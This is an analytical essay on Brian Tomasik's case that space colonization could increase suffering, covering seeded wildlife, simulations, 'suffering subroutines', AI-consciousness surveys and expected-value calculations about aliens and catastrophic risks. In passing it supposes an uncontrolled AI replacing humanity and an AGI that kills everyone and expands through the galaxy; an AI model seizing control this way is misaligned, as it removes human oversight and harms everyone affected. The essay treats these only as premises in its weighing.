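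There are reasons to expect that the descendants of those microbes would suffer, even if they looked nothing like animals on Earth. O'Brien (2022), in *Directed Panspermia, Wild Animal Suffering, and the Ethics of World-Creation*, argues that suffering is a predictable result of natural selection and would prevail on a seeded planet too. *The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth*, a draft paper from late 2025, proposes that selection favors animals that feel pain because pain is a simple and effective way to keep them away from things that would kill them. The draft cites evidence that punishment guides behavior better than reward, and adds that missing a reward is frustrating, while escaping a punishment brings hardly any pleasure.

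This makes it likely that some suffering would evolve, but it doesn't show that suffering would outweigh pleasure, because selection also favors animals that enjoy eating and mating. The idea that relief is hardly a pleasure is also implausible, since people can feel very good when a biopsy comes back clear.

Even on Earth, we may be unable to settle whether wild animals' suffering outweighs their happiness. *The unproven and unprovable case for net wild animal suffering*, an EA Forum post directed at Tomasik, asks how many hours of eating grass make up for five minutes of being eaten alive. The post accepts that wild animals suffer but denies that anyone can show their lives to be good or bad on balance.

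*The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth* avoids this difficulty by relying on weaker premises. Someone can oppose creating a biosphere without believing that nature contains more suffering than pleasure. It may be enough that the act is irreversible and the evidence is poor, or that a small surplus of pleasure doesn't justify bringing creatures into existence. The draft also answers what it calls the logger argument, that anyone who opposes putting wildlife on Mars must want to get rid of wildlife on Earth. It replies that we can condemn parents who conceive a child they intend to abandon without wanting to kill orphans.

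Other defenders of panspermia think that life or ecosystems have value apart from anyone's welfare. The draft quotes the philosopher Oskari Sivula, who warns that it could be reckless to risk creating vast amounts of suffering, which we know to be bad, for something that is only plausibly good.

These are good arguments against seeding planets, but they are less useful for reversing Bostrom's argument, because reluctance to gamble with animals' lives doesn't make h − k·s negative. To show that it is negative, Tomasik needs either the stronger claim that wild animals' lives are bad on balance or a high exchange rate between happiness and suffering. He can claim that seeding would raise total suffering without either assumption, since a planet with any suffering animals has more suffering than a lifeless one.

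A simpler objection, in Centauri Dreams, is that all life involves suffering, and yet we choose to live. But those who make that choice are mostly adult humans, and nobody can ask the young fish that starve in their first week whether they would choose the same.

Soryl and Sandberg call for a temporary moratorium on directed panspermia until we can predict its long-term results. They agree on this although one leans toward biocentrism, which values life in itself, and the other toward welfarism, which values only how living beings fare. Waiting has a drawback that Bostrom would recognize, because each year the expansion of the universe puts about three more galaxies, with about a billion potentially habitable planets, permanently out of our reach. If, for illustration, three billion galaxies are within reach now, a year's delay loses one billionth of them. By Bostrom's reasoning, that delay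 is worthwhile if it improves the chance of a good outcome by more than one in a billion.

In *The Case Against The Stars*, Peppiatt (2026) extends the call for delay to self-sufficient colonies and vast digital populations. Peppiatt argues that we shouldn't do something now if it is effectively irreversible, carries a real risk of a catastrophe we can't yet reliably prevent, and would bring comparable benefits if done later. The third condition is the doubtful one. Someone who fears that humanity will go extinct before it settles space will deny that the benefits of waiting are comparable, and Peppiatt would postpone even a colony that could survive a disaster on Earth. The argument works better against sending out microbes, which would do almost nothing for human survival.

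Tomasik himself doubts that biological life will matter much in space. He estimates that terraforming would take at least thousands of years, while digital minds as intelligent as humans should take at most a few hundred and wouldn't need terraformed planets. Even biological settlers might not terraform. *Wild animal welfare in the far future* suggests that terraforming will be rare because rotating space habitats would be easier to build, and Baumann (2020), in *Thoughts on space colonisation*, thinks other planets are more like Antarctica than the Americas. Directed panspermia is the more serious version of this scenario, because sending cheap capsules of microbes avoids the delay and difficulty of terraforming. But if Tomasik is right that most spacefaring minds will be digital, most of the animals we should worry about may be simulated.

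### Simulated creatures

Tomasik defines the two digital scenarios in *A Dialogue on Suffering Subroutines* (2013), published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with future suffering. A sentient simulation is an explicit model of an organism, accurate enough to count as conscious. A suffering subroutine is a process that may matter morally even though someone runs it for another purpose, and it need not model anything.

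In 2011 Tomasik imagined people re-creating their own history, including its death camps and mental illness, and scientists running trillions of simulated learners, each aware enough to feel what a mouse feels when a cat catches it. He later added motives other than curiosity about the past. For example, a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, might simulate evolution on many kinds of planets to learn what kinds of aliens exist.

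An AI at war might also run simulations to plan its battles, much as some game-playing programs choose a move by playing out many possible continuations and seeing which tend to end well, a method called Monte Carlo tree search. If the AI had to predict how soldiers behave under fire, each simulation might contain frightened soldiers.

Many people would run simulations for entertainment alone. Tomasik imagines virtual worlds where the forest animals are lifelike, and so are the monsters that players fight. Even a simulated living room might contain insects that fly into a hot lamp. Some environmentalists might simulate nature for its own sake and try to keep it undisturbed.

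But most of these purposes don't require detailed minds. Meteorologists forecast storms without tracking every molecule, and a military planner could represent each soldier with a few numbers for morale and accuracy. Simulating detailed minds would also use computing power that a competitive civilization would want for other things. Tomasik grants that rough models sometimes work, but he thinks simulations of war would need fine detail to be accurate.

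Tomasik is probably right about some cases. It may be hard to predict a creature with a complicated brain without reproducing much of what the brain does, and a scientist studying minds can't leave them out of the simulation. That is a reason to expect some detailed simulations, but not much of a reason to expect the "decillions" of conscious learners in his essay (a decillion is 10³³).

The philosopher Crane (2026), in *Could 'real existing AI' be sentient?*, makes the more basic objection that a simulation of something is not a copy of it. A simulated rainstorm, to use a stock example, gets nobody wet, and a program that models an animal in pain may likewise contain no pain. The usual answer is computational functionalism, the view that having a mind is a matter of performing the right computations, whatever the hardware. Crane replies that this assumes what is in dispute.

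His objection applies equally to Bostrom's argument. If computation isn't enough for experience, neither the 10³⁸ simulated people nor the simulated victims would feel anything, which leaves 10²³ biological humans and whatever animals they bring with them. Anyone who rejects sentient simulations must therefore also give up the figure of 10²⁹ happy lives per second. Someone who is unsure whether software can feel should discount the simulated happiness and the simulated suffering by the same factor.

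Even if simulated creatures can feel, their lives might not be bad. A faithful simulation of wild nature would reproduce starvation and early death, so the dispute about whether wild lives are worth living applies to it too. A game designer, however, could leave the starvation out. Tomasik's strongest examples are therefore the scientific simulations, where removing the unpleasant parts would spoil the result.

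Keeping humans in control would not clearly help. Tomasik thinks humans are probably more compassionate than the average alien civilization, but also more likely to simulate creatures like themselves, which are more likely to be sentient. He compares humans with a paperclip maximizer, a hypothetical AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It wouldn't simulate a savanna for pleasure, but it would still do science and need a great many robots and programs to run its mines and factories.

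### Suffering inside useful programs

Tomasik learned from Carl Shulman in 2009 that such working programs might matter ethically. He coined the phrase "suffering subroutines" in his 2011 Felicifia post, partly because it went well with "sentient simulations".

Tomasik's main example is reinforcement learning, the learning by reward and punishment that had worried Östman. An advanced AI might run enormous numbers of programs that learn this way as parts of larger calculations. If they worked enough like the pain systems in our brains, we might conclude that they suffered, but their owners might keep running them because they were profitable. Tomasik pictures them in Matrioshka brains, hypothetical nested shells of computers that surround a star and use nearly all its light. In another paper, he suggests that some present-day robots and learning programs may be marginally sentient.

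The subroutines could also be more sophisticated. In the dialogue, an AI trying to understand string theory divides the work among rival teams of programs and gives more computing power to teams that make discoveries. A discovery could feel like added pleasure in an already pleasant state, as in Pearce's gradients of bliss, or like brief relief from discomfort.

This argument makes the unusual assumption that part of a system can suffer without the whole knowing about it. Reducing Suffering's *What Are Suffering Subroutines* illustrates this with a philosophers' thought experiment in which the citizens of China telephone one another in a pattern that reproduces the signals in a brain. If the arrangement as a whole has a mind, that mind could be happy while the citizens were miserable. A paradise of blissful simulated people might likewise contain suffering that none of them could detect.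 The example shows that the assumption is coherent, but we already know that citizens can suffer, and we don't know whether parts of a program can.

Tomasik uses global workspace theory to argue that they might. On this theory, many unconscious processes in the brain compete for attention, and consciousness is the broadcast of the winner's message to all the others. News organizations do something similar when they pick a few stories and send them to millions of people, who then change what they do, and so do stock exchanges when they announce prices. When the skeptical character in the dialogue asks whether news reports and stock exchanges are really conscious, Tomasik's character answers that he doesn't know.

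Many readers will take this as a reason to doubt the theory, or at least Tomasik's broad reading of it. In a footnote, he quotes a summary of a conversation with the philosopher David Chalmers, according to which it doesn't follow from the theory holding for brains that every system with a global workspace is conscious.

A very broad standard also undermines the worry about colonization. Two electrons repel each other, which we could describe as a preference for being apart. Tomasik admits that if this counts, ordinary particles vastly outnumber any software. But those particles exist whether or not anyone turns them into computers, so colonization might barely change the total. The scenario works only if the standard includes simple learning programs but excludes electrons.

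Thomas Metzinger's criteria for suffering would exclude most simple programs. He proposes that a system suffers only if it is conscious, experiences the suffering as its own, is in a state that feels bad, and cannot doubt that state. Tomasik replies that a person can be in pain without thinking of the pain as theirs, and that only a complicated mind can doubt its feelings, so simple minds meet the last condition automatically. His reply about ownership is convincing for a human in agony, because pain may overwhelm a person's sense of self, but it is less convincing for a program that never had one.

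Shulman himself made the most damaging objection, commenting that there can be "smiling happy subroutines too" and that he would rather call them sentient subroutines. If happiness also counts, the possibility of such subroutines gives no general reason to expect a worse world.

Tomasik largely agrees that we can't tell happy subroutines from suffering ones. Whether a program's scores are positive or negative doesn't tell us, since all-positive scores can often replace penalties. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the shortest route through a network, is another of his examples. It might be happy because it almost always finds the route, or frustrated because it spends nearly all its running time without having found it. He thinks asking whether a simple learner is happy or miserable is like asking whether a waist-high boulder on a beach is more of a table or more of a chair.

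He concludes that people who give suffering extra weight should prefer fewer subroutines. That follows for them but not for everyone. Suppose a subroutine is equally likely to have one unit of happiness or one unit of suffering. Its expected value is

0.5 − 0.5k

With equal weights, the result is zero when k = 1 and −4.5 when k = 10. So a negative-leaning utilitarian can object to these programs because of uncertainty alone, while a classical utilitarian needs evidence that they would suffer more than they enjoyed. Tomasik even expects worker programs to like their work. Humans evolved to dislike effort because the dislike saved energy, and a designer would have no reason to copy it.

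The scenario also assumes that competition would override pity. Tomasik cites Bostrom's essay *The Future of Human Evolution*, in which agents with no interest in leisure or friendship outcompete those that value them, unless a single authority controls the competition. Shulman thought that humane people could prevent suffering subroutines if they weren't under competitive pressure.

Even ruthless competitors need a reason to choose a painful design. If programs guided by degrees of pleasure work equally well, designers can choose them without losing any advantage, so a little compassion is enough. Competition is a serious problem only if pain works better or takes fewer resources, and nobody has shown that it does for software.

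### What researchers think about digital minds

Both digital scenarios, like Bostrom's larger estimate, depend on whether software can have experiences. Research on this question has grown a lot since 2011, but researchers still disagree.

*Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) reports a survey of 67 experts in digital minds, AI, philosophy, forecasting and related fields. Their median estimate was a 90 percent chance that computer systems with subjective experience are possible in principle. They gave a 20 percent chance that such systems would exist by 2030 and 65 percent by 2100.

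AI researchers gave similar long-range forecasts in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), with medians of 25 percent for 2034 and 70 percent for 2100. Their median for the systems of 2024 was only 1 percent, but the average was about 12 percent, so some of them must have given much higher figures.

If these forecasts are roughly right, digital minds will arrive well within the few hundred years Tomasik allowed, and long before anyone finishes terraforming a planet. But the forecasters had no accepted test for experience, and *Futures with Digital Minds* warns that its sample may contain too many people who consider digital minds especially likely or important. Those experts also disagreed about whether digital minds would have good or bad lives overall, so the high probabilities make both Bostrom's happy populations and Tomasik's miserable ones more plausible but give little help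 in choosing between them.

Rethink Priorities, a research organization, has tried a more systematic approach, using a model described in *First-ever systematic, probabilistic benchmark of AI consciousness*. Experts judged which of more than 200 properties that might indicate consciousness were present in four systems: humans, chickens, the best language models of 2024, and ELIZA, a simple conversation program from the 1960s. From these judgments, the model estimates how likely each system is to be conscious according to 13 perspectives, then combines the estimates, giving more weight to perspectives that experts find credible.

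The combined figure is only as reliable as those weights. *If AIs are conscious, then they likely deserve moral consideration* quotes the project's warnings that the perspectives disagree strikingly about language models and that the final probability can change a lot with the starting probability. We can use the model to find which disagreements matter, but not to determine which perspective is correct.

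Philosophers and other researchers still disagree widely about AI consciousness. Berg (2025), in *The Evidence for AI Consciousness, Today*, thinks the evidence no longer allows us to dismiss the possibility that the most advanced AIs are conscious. *The state of AI consciousness research*, an overview from 2026, notes that Anthropic and Google DeepMind, two leading AI companies, employ researchers on the subject. The researchers hope that methods from cognitive science can rule out some answers without first explaining why experience exists at all. Crane, responding to Jonathan Birch, a philosopher who is skeptical about today's systems, rejects all three of Birch's reasons for taking future AI sentience seriously.

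The surveys and the model are about whole systems, so they are more relevant to simulated people than to subroutines, which Tomasik describes as parts too simple to speak up for themselves. Even a convincing demonstration that a chatbot was conscious would not show whether its components had experiences of their own.

### Why more energy could mean more suffering

Pearce has proposed "cosmic rescue missions", in which colonizers would end all animal suffering on every planet they reached. Tomasik thinks total suffering would probably rise even if these missions succeeded, because life on a planet captures only a tiny fraction of the energy its star gives off. A civilization that captured more could run far more computation than all the animal brains on the planet. Unless each unit of computation involved very little suffering, the added suffering would exceed what the missions had removed.

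Tomasik gives no numbers, but we can illustrate the argument with rough ones:

- The sun gives off about 4 × 10²⁶ watts.
- Plants and other organisms that live on sunlight capture about 10¹⁴ watts on Earth, and nearly all animals depend on that energy.
- Suppose a civilization captures a tenth of the sun's output, or 4 × 10²⁵ watts, and spends it all on computing.

The civilization then uses 4 × 10¹¹ times as much energy as life on Earth does. Call the suffering of Earth's wild animals one unit, and let r be the suffering per watt of computing compared with the suffering per watt of Earth's living things. The change in total suffering is

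4 × 10¹¹ × r − 1

The −1 represents the animals' suffering, which the colonizers have ended. The two terms balance when r is 2.5 × 10⁻¹², or one part in 400 billion. If r is one in a million, the colonizers remove one unit of suffering and add 400,000. Around a star with no animals, suffering increases if r is above zero.

Even with a threshold that low, colonization might not increase suffering, because r could be exactly zero. A pocket calculator presumably produces no suffering per watt, no matter how many are running. If only unusual kinds of programs can suffer, a careful civilization could avoid running them however much energy it used.

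Some doubt about this is enough to keep the expected total high. Suppose someone is 99.9 percent sure that r will be zero and thinks it will otherwise be one in a million. The expected value of r is then one in a billion, and the civilization adds 400 units of suffering on average. The calculation depends on how far we can trust such small probabilities, a problem that also came up with laboratory universes.

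A civilization with more energy could also create more happiness, so the energy argument gives a strong reason to expect more total suffering, but not to expect more suffering than happiness. The balance between them depends partly on whether pleasure takes as much energy to produce as pain. Shulman argued in 2012 that it does, as Knutsson (2017) recounts.

Tomasik doesn't say what his black swans would be, but he gives examples of how one might do harm or good. If people discovered a huge new source of computing power, most would use it to run more minds, some of which might suffer terribly. On the other hand, we might learn that some ordinary physical processes involve suffering and find a way to change them. He sees perhaps a 10 percent chance that, after enough reflection, he would come to hold such a broad view of suffering.

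The table sets out what each scenario has to assume, both to happen at all and to make the future bad on balance.

| Scenario | Assumption about minds | Assumption about motives | What would make it bad on balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife on other planets | Animals there would evolve or keep the capacity to suffer | Someone values spreading life, or wants habitable planets, and doesn't wait for digital settlers | Wild lives contain more suffering than happiness, or suffering counts for much more |
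| Sentient simulations | The right computation is enough for experience | Science, planning, war or entertainment requires detailed minds | Simulators reproduce miserable lives and don't create enough happy ones to compensate |
| Suffering subroutines | Small parts of a program can suffer, even if the whole can't tell | Painful designs have a practical advantage, and competition overrides pity | The programs suffer more than they enjoy, or suffering gets extra weight |
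| Black swans | Depends on the discovery | People use new powers carelessly | Harmful surprises outweigh helpful ones |

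## Tomasik's estimate that colonization adds suffering, and what he concluded from it

Tomasik's 70 percent is the probability that colonizing space would cause more suffering than it prevents. The figure doesn't count happiness, though he grants in a footnote that colonization would plausibly increase happiness too, and that some people think this makes up for the risk. He also sets aside any deals that people worried about suffering might make with people who want to colonize.

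Tomasik's estimate has hardly changed. He put it at about 75 percent in a note of March 2013 and puts it at 72 percent in *Summary of My Beliefs and Values on Big Questions*. He describes most of the numbers there as "quick intuitive guesses", so the difference means little.

The probability also doesn't measure how much suffering colonization would add or prevent. If a typical good outcome prevents as much suffering as a typical bad one adds, the average outcome is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, where −1 is a typical bad outcome. But if the good outcome prevented more than about 2.3 times as much as the bad one added, colonization would reduce suffering on average, even though it would probably increase it.

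### One question, answered 1 percent and 99 percent

Pablo Stafforini, a friend of Tomasik's and a classical utilitarian, tested how much they agreed. In *My beliefs*, he took a table of Tomasik's opinions, deleted the answers, sorted the rows alphabetically and filled in his own answers before looking at Tomasik's. Tomasik had put the probability that human-inspired colonization of space would "cause net suffering if it happens" at 71 percent, while Stafforini put it at 1 percent.

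Stafforini took "net suffering" to mean more suffering than happiness. He thought this very unlikely, because the agents shaping the future would strongly prefer happiness and would have driven most other sentient creatures extinct. Then he considered that Tomasik might have meant more suffering than existed before colonization. He called that "virtually certain" and put its probability at 99 percent.

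Part of the 70-point gap came from the wording. Tomasik later agreed he had phrased the question badly and changed it to ask whether colonization would cause more suffering than it prevents. Tomasik himself answered slightly below 50 percent on Stafforini's original reading, measuring happiness and suffering as a typical classical utilitarian would.

That still leaves a large disagreement between 1 percent and nearly 50 percent. Tomasik was thinking of futures in which a powerful few control a powerless many, as has often happened in history, or in which most sentient beings are ignored, as animals are now. Stafforini's argument about agents who prefer happiness, like DanielLC's on Felicifia, is convincing for the agents in charge but much less so for everyone else. Stafforini has since disowned both the 1 percent and 99 percent figures, so they are useful mainly for showing how much the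 wording matters.

Even the 99 percent is an answer to a slightly different question from Tomasik's. Stafforini compared suffering after colonization with suffering before it, while Tomasik compares a universe that humans colonize with the same universe if they don't. Suppose humans spread through space and suffering rises a thousandfold, but aliens would otherwise have colonized the same space and caused twice as much. Suffering would be higher than before, but colonization would have prevented more than it caused. Most of Tomasik's remaining 30 percent depends on possibilities like this, in which there is or will be suffering elsewhere in space that humans could prevent or reduce.

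### Rescuing aliens and trading with them

The most direct way to help would be one of Pearce's cosmic rescue missions. Probes would re-engineer the animals on other planets so that they no longer felt pain or, in a grimmer version, kill them all.

Tomasik likes the idea but doubts that it would accomplish much. Nobody has found any alien life. If it exists, most of it is probably like bacteria or plants, and even intelligent aliens might lack the kind of emotions we care about. He also doubts that humanity would support the missions. Environmentalists would want to leave alien habitats alone, and other people wouldn't want to use the energy unless they also planned to mine the planets.

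Spreading wildlife seems to Tomasik easier than relieving suffering on other planets in nearly every way. We know that animals from Earth can suffer. The planets that could support life may considerably outnumber those that already have it, and almost any planet could supply material for computers that simulate wildlife. Seeding a planet with a capsule of microbes is also simpler than sending a rescue probe, which would have to recognize suffering in unfamiliar creatures and work out how to stop it without making things worse.

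These comparisons show that adding wildlife would be easier than removing its suffering, but not that anyone would want to add it, and Tomasik admits that humans might not support spreading life very much. He also thinks it moderately likely that consciousness evolves in most intelligent species, because it seems useful for planning and for modelling oneself, which makes the rescue argument a little stronger than his list suggests. His main reply is that colonizers would use far more energy than the wildlife they rescued, and so would probably add more suffering than they removed. In a chapter on the same hope, Peppiatt also rejects the view that humanity could reliably relieve alien suffering by colonizing space.

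The trade in painful computations that Tomasik had suggested on Felicifia is less ambitious, because it requires only that aliens be willing to make a deal. A civilization that cares less about each additional star it controls might give up some of the last few in return for something it values more.

This would help most if humans were unusually compassionate. Tomasik thinks they probably are, since they are much more empathetic than the average animal, perhaps because of parental instincts and a long history of trade. But he acknowledges that any species that builds spaceships presumably had to cooperate too. His other reason is that we tend to agree with the morals we grew up with. That gives us a reason to prefer human values by our own standards, but it doesn't show that humans would cause less pain.

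He weighs these gains against the simulations that humans themselves would run. The gains are less certain, because we can trade only with aliens who exist, are within reach and want something from us, whereas humans who colonize space will certainly have the computing power to run these simulations.

### Colonizing before aliens do

Humans might also prevent suffering by reaching a region of space before a crueler civilization does. Tomasik takes this possibility more seriously than rescue missions, and works out how likely such aliens would have to be for this argument to hold.

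Suppose that colonization by aliens causes 1 unit of suffering and colonization guided by humane values causes 0.5. Let P be the probability that aliens will colonize our region later if we don't. If humane values were sure to guide our expansion, colonizing would cause 0.5 units of suffering and staying home would cause P units on average, so we should colonize if P is above 50 percent.

But humane values might lose control. Competition could distort them, or an AI with other goals could replace us, and Tomasik assumes that either would be as bad as alien colonization. He gives this even odds, which he suspects is too optimistic, given how often one dominant power has replaced another on Earth. The expected value of going is then

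0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × (−0.5) = −0.75

and the expected value of staying is −P. Going is better only if P is above 75 percent.

The same reasoning gives a general rule. Let Q be the chance that humane values lose control, and c the suffering that humane colonization would cause as a fraction of what aliens would cause. Then we should go only if

P > Q + (1 − Q) × c

| Suffering from humane colonization (aliens = 1) | Chance that humane values lose control | How likely later aliens must be |
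|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 55% |
| 0.1 | 20% | 28% |
| 1 | Any | Never enough |

With Q at 50 percent, the threshold can't fall below 50 percent, however kind humans are. A much lower threshold requires believing both that humane values would cause little suffering and that they would probably stay in control. If humans are no better than aliens, which is possible if humans run more simulations of human-like minds, colonizing first can't help.

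Tomasik then drops the assumption that an uncontrolled AI would be exactly as bad as aliens. Let h be the suffering it would cause, and suppose aliens are as likely as we are to lose control to one. With even odds on both sides, the threshold becomes

P > (h + 0.5) / (h + 1)

Tomasik writes the harm as a negative number, so his signs are reversed. The threshold is 50 percent if the AI causes no suffering, 75 percent if h is 1, and about 92 percent if h is 5. The more suffering the AI would cause, the stronger the case for staying home, because going always means running the risk of building one, while if we stay, someone runs that risk only if aliens arrive.

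Stafforini expects uncontrolled AI to produce no suffering, which would put the threshold at 50 percent. Tomasik is unsure whether AI under human control would lead to less suffering than uncontrolled AI, and gives that claim only 52 percent in the later table of his beliefs. The figures of −0.5 and −1 are therefore a concession for the sake of argument, closer to what an optimist about human values would choose than to his own view.

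### How likely are later colonizers?

Tomasik thought it hard to justify a value of P above 75 percent. We see no aliens in a galaxy with billions of stars, and the usual explanation is that at least one step from a lifeless planet to a spacefaring civilization is extremely improbable. Tomasik's table gives a 67 percent probability that we see no aliens because planets like Earth are rare. If their rarity also meant that nobody would ever reach our region, P could be at most 33 percent.

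Newer estimates are higher. Finnveden (2019), in *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox*, starts from the observations that we exist and that no aliens have reached our galaxy. A sufficiently large universe contains many exact copies of us, and more of them if civilizations arise easily. On some theories of rational choice, we should choose as if we were deciding for all our copies. Our decisions then matter most if civilizations are common, so we should act as if they are. But civilizations can't be too common, or some would have reached our galaxy by now.

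Combining these considerations, Finnveden gets a median of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ for the chance that an Earth-like planet produces a civilization that travels between galaxies. In a simulation where such civilizations spread at 80 percent of the speed of light, we claim about 5 percent of the space we could reach. If we had stayed home, aliens would have taken 64 percent of that share, and the rest would have stayed empty. With other reasonable settings, the aliens' portion was between about 50 and 80 percent.

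*Other civilizations would recover 84% of our cosmic resources*, a 2025 post, treats Finnveden's 64 percent as conservative and 84 percent as the better estimate, based on later simulations by Tristan Cook.

We can apply these figures to Tomasik's argument with Finnveden's formula for the value of expansion, which is v − q × a for each unit of space we claim. Here v is the value of our having the space, a is the value of aliens having it, and q is the fraction that aliens would otherwise have taken. With Tomasik's values of −0.75 for us and −1 for aliens, the formula becomes q − 0.75. The result is −0.11 if q is 64 percent, so we should not expand, but +0.09 if q is 84 percent, so we should.

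Neither answer is secure, since both estimates depend on counting the choices of our copies. Under causal decision theory, which counts only what our own choice causes, aliens would recover little of what we gave up, according to the 2025 post, and Tomasik's original conclusion stands. Anyone who uses the other theories to reach 84 percent must also accept that, if our choices are linked to those of similar minds, our staying home makes it slightly more likely that other civilizations stay home too. Tomasik raised this point but thought it weak, because he expects such links between civilizations on different planets to be small.

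Later colonizers might even come from Earth. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* (2013), Tomasik guesses that if humans died out, there would be about a 10 percent chance of another species colonizing space. Earth should remain habitable for about a billion years, and it took only about 400 million to get from early insects and fish to us. If such a species were as bad as aliens, this 10 percent chance would lower the required probability of aliens from 75 percent to about 72. Tomasik contrasts bonobos with chimpanzees to show that the replacement might be better or worse than we are, but he thinks a random species would probably be less compassionate than humans.

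The aliens' likely behavior also matters to Bostrom's side. Finnveden calculates that, at 64 percent, someone who thinks human colonization is good and alien colonization equally bad should value our survival 1.64 times as much as they would if aliens didn't matter. Two people who disagree completely about the future could therefore both want humans to colonize space before aliens do. Tomasik says calculations like these are a main reason he is uncertain whether Earth-based colonization would be good or bad.

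### From a button to a nuclear war

In 2013, Tomasik said that if he had to decide immediately whether to press a button that would prevent our descendants from colonizing the galaxy, he would press it. But he thought this choice had little bearing on actual work to reduce existential risk. Unlike pressing the button, preventing a war or a pandemic affects what sort of civilization does the colonizing as well as whether colonization happens. People who have lived through a catastrophe may be more frightened, more tribal and less concerned about the suffering of others.

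He tried to weigh these effects for nuclear winter, with the following guesses:

- Colonization has an average value of −0.4, from the 70 and 30 percent above.
- The chance that a nuclear winter permanently ends technological progress is 0.004.
- For each such case there are about 40 nuclear disasters that civilization survives, which makes their probability 0.16.
- A future without a nuclear disaster is 5 percent less barbaric than one with it.
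- The probability of colonization is 0.2.

Preventing nuclear war makes colonization more likely, which is bad on these assumptions, but it also makes colonization less barbaric. Tomasik's sum is

(−0.4)(0.004) + (0.16 × 5%)(0.2) = −0.0016 + 0.0016 = 0

He says that he "rigged" the numbers to balance, though he found them plausible.

However, the left-hand term assumes that every civilization that avoids a permanent standstill colonizes space, while the right-hand term assumes that only a fifth do. If only a fifth do in both terms, preventing a standstill raises the probability of colonization by only 0.004 × 0.2 = 0.0008, and the harm shrinks to −0.00032.

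Tomasik also calculates the harm of extra colonization from its average value, −0.4, but the 5 percent improvement from −1, the value of a bad colonization. Using −0.4 for both would make the improvement 0.02 and reduce the benefit to 0.16 × 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.00064.

| Version of the sum | Harm from more colonization | Benefit from less barbarity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomasik's original | −0.0016 | 0.0016 | 0 |
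| Baseline of −0.4 in both terms | −0.0016 | 0.00064 | −0.00096 |
| Colonization probability of 0.2 in both terms | −0.00032 | 0.0016 | 0.00128 |
| Both changes | −0.00032 | 0.00064 | 0.00032 |

One could defend his choice of baseline, because he illustrates the 5 percent with a war that has a 5 percent chance of turning a future worth −1 into one worth −2. He may therefore have meant a fixed amount of harm instead of a share of the average. But the mismatch in the probability of colonization is harder to defend, and once we correct it the total is positive with either baseline. His own guesses therefore imply that someone who wanted less suffering should have favored preventing nuclear war.

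With both changes, the value and probability of colonization appear in both terms, so they affect only the size of the total. Its sign depends on the number of survivable disasters for each civilization-ending one, multiplied by how much worse each survivable one makes the future. Prevention is good if the product is above 1. Here it is 40 × 5% = 2, so the 5 percent could fall to 2.5 percent before the answer changed.

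It could easily fall that far. Tomasik thought a humane society would make little difference if competition pushed human values aside. A single controlling authority could restrain such competition, but in 2013 he was confident only that one was more than 25 percent likely if humans survived. If the 5 percent applies only in that quarter of cases, the product drops to 0.5 and preventing nuclear war becomes bad on balance. Tomasik's later estimate of 72 percent raises it to 1.44. Living through a disaster might also make people more concerned about suffering. Tomasik noticed that trauma or depression had done this to many suffering-focused people he knew. He still thought social chaos would more likely do harm, because frightened people have less time to reflect on what they owe to others.

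### Why he became less convinced

On 19 March 2013 Tomasik added a note saying that, after reading more, he found this argument less convincing. He had become more worried that work to reduce extinction risk might be causing astronomical amounts of suffering on balance.

The Center on Long-Term Risk essay expands the argument, adding war as the main link between near-term disasters and distant suffering. Just as wars drove most countries' nuclear programs, hostile governments might race to build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with human-level abilities across the board, before anyone had made it safe or humane. Tomasik guessed that such a race could make the future worse by 10, 50, 100 or even 1,000 percent. If so, preventing war would easily pass the test above.

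But in July 2015 he withdrew his support for reducing existential risks other than those from AGI, mainly because some dangers, such as engineered diseases released on purpose, seemed fairly likely to kill everyone relative to their chance of causing mere mayhem. There seemed to be fewer survivable disasters for each one that ended humanity than in the nuclear calculation.

The same essay quotes a 2008 survey on global catastrophic risks, which gives a rough idea of how much this varies. The break-even column shows how much worse each survivable disaster would have to make the future for prevention to reduce suffering.

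| Disaster | Chance of over a million deaths | Chance of extinction | Survivable disasters per extinction | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural pandemic | 60% | 0.05% | About 1,200 | 0.08% |
| Nuclear war | 30% | 1% | 29 | 3.4% |
| Engineered pandemic | 30% | 2% | 14 | 7.1% |
| Nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 5% | 4 | 25% |

The ratios are crude because the percentages are medians of people's guesses. Also, a disaster that kills a million people would change a civilization's values much less than one that kills a billion. Counting only disasters with over a billion deaths raises the break-even figure to about 11 percent for nuclear war and 25 percent for engineered pandemics. Even so, the table helps explain why he changed his mind. On his premises, the case for preventing natural pandemics is strong, but the case for preventing the disasters most likely to leave no survivors is weak.

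He was also doubtful about disaster shelters and space colonies. They would not prevent the chaos of a catastrophe, but they would help humans survive it and colonize space later, perhaps with harsher values.

AGI is the exception because it would probably not leave space empty. A machine that killed everyone would still need energy and materials for whatever goal it had, so most such machines would spread through the galaxy. Human extinction prevents the suffering Tomasik fears only if nothing else expands in our place.

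### Bargaining with the colonizers

Tomasik did not recommend extinction. He wrote that even if catastrophes turned out to be good for the far future, suffering-focused people should never support them, because so many others care deeply about preventing the immediate harm, and should instead look for improvements that everyone can accept.

His reasons are mostly strategic. Tomasik thinks someone will continue developing the technology for colonization, and that it would be hard to stop them without extreme measures. He expects those who continue to end up with most of the world's power and to want to colonize space. Because fighting them has only a tiny chance of success, he would rather tell them to go ahead, on condition that they take more care to prevent suffering.

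Some made-up numbers show why promoting safeguards could be the better gamble. Suppose a campaign against colonization has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing all the suffering colonization would cause, and a campaign for safeguards has a one-in-a-thousand chance of preventing a tenth of it. The expected reduction is 10⁻⁶ of that suffering for the first campaign and 10⁻⁴ for the second, a hundred times as much. There is also the 30 percent chance that colonization would prevent more suffering than it causes. In that case, stopping it would be a mistake, but safeguards would still be worthwhile.

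Tomasik (2013) argues in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* that compromise can benefit both sides, because each avoids the risk of losing everything in a winner-takes-all contest. For example, if the colonizers have a 99 percent chance of getting their way, they could instead accept a deal that guarantees it but requires them to spend half a percent of their resources on preventing suffering. They would then have 99.5 percent of those resources for certain instead of 99 percent on average. If that half percent could prevent half the suffering, the other side would do far better than with its 1 percent chance of winning.

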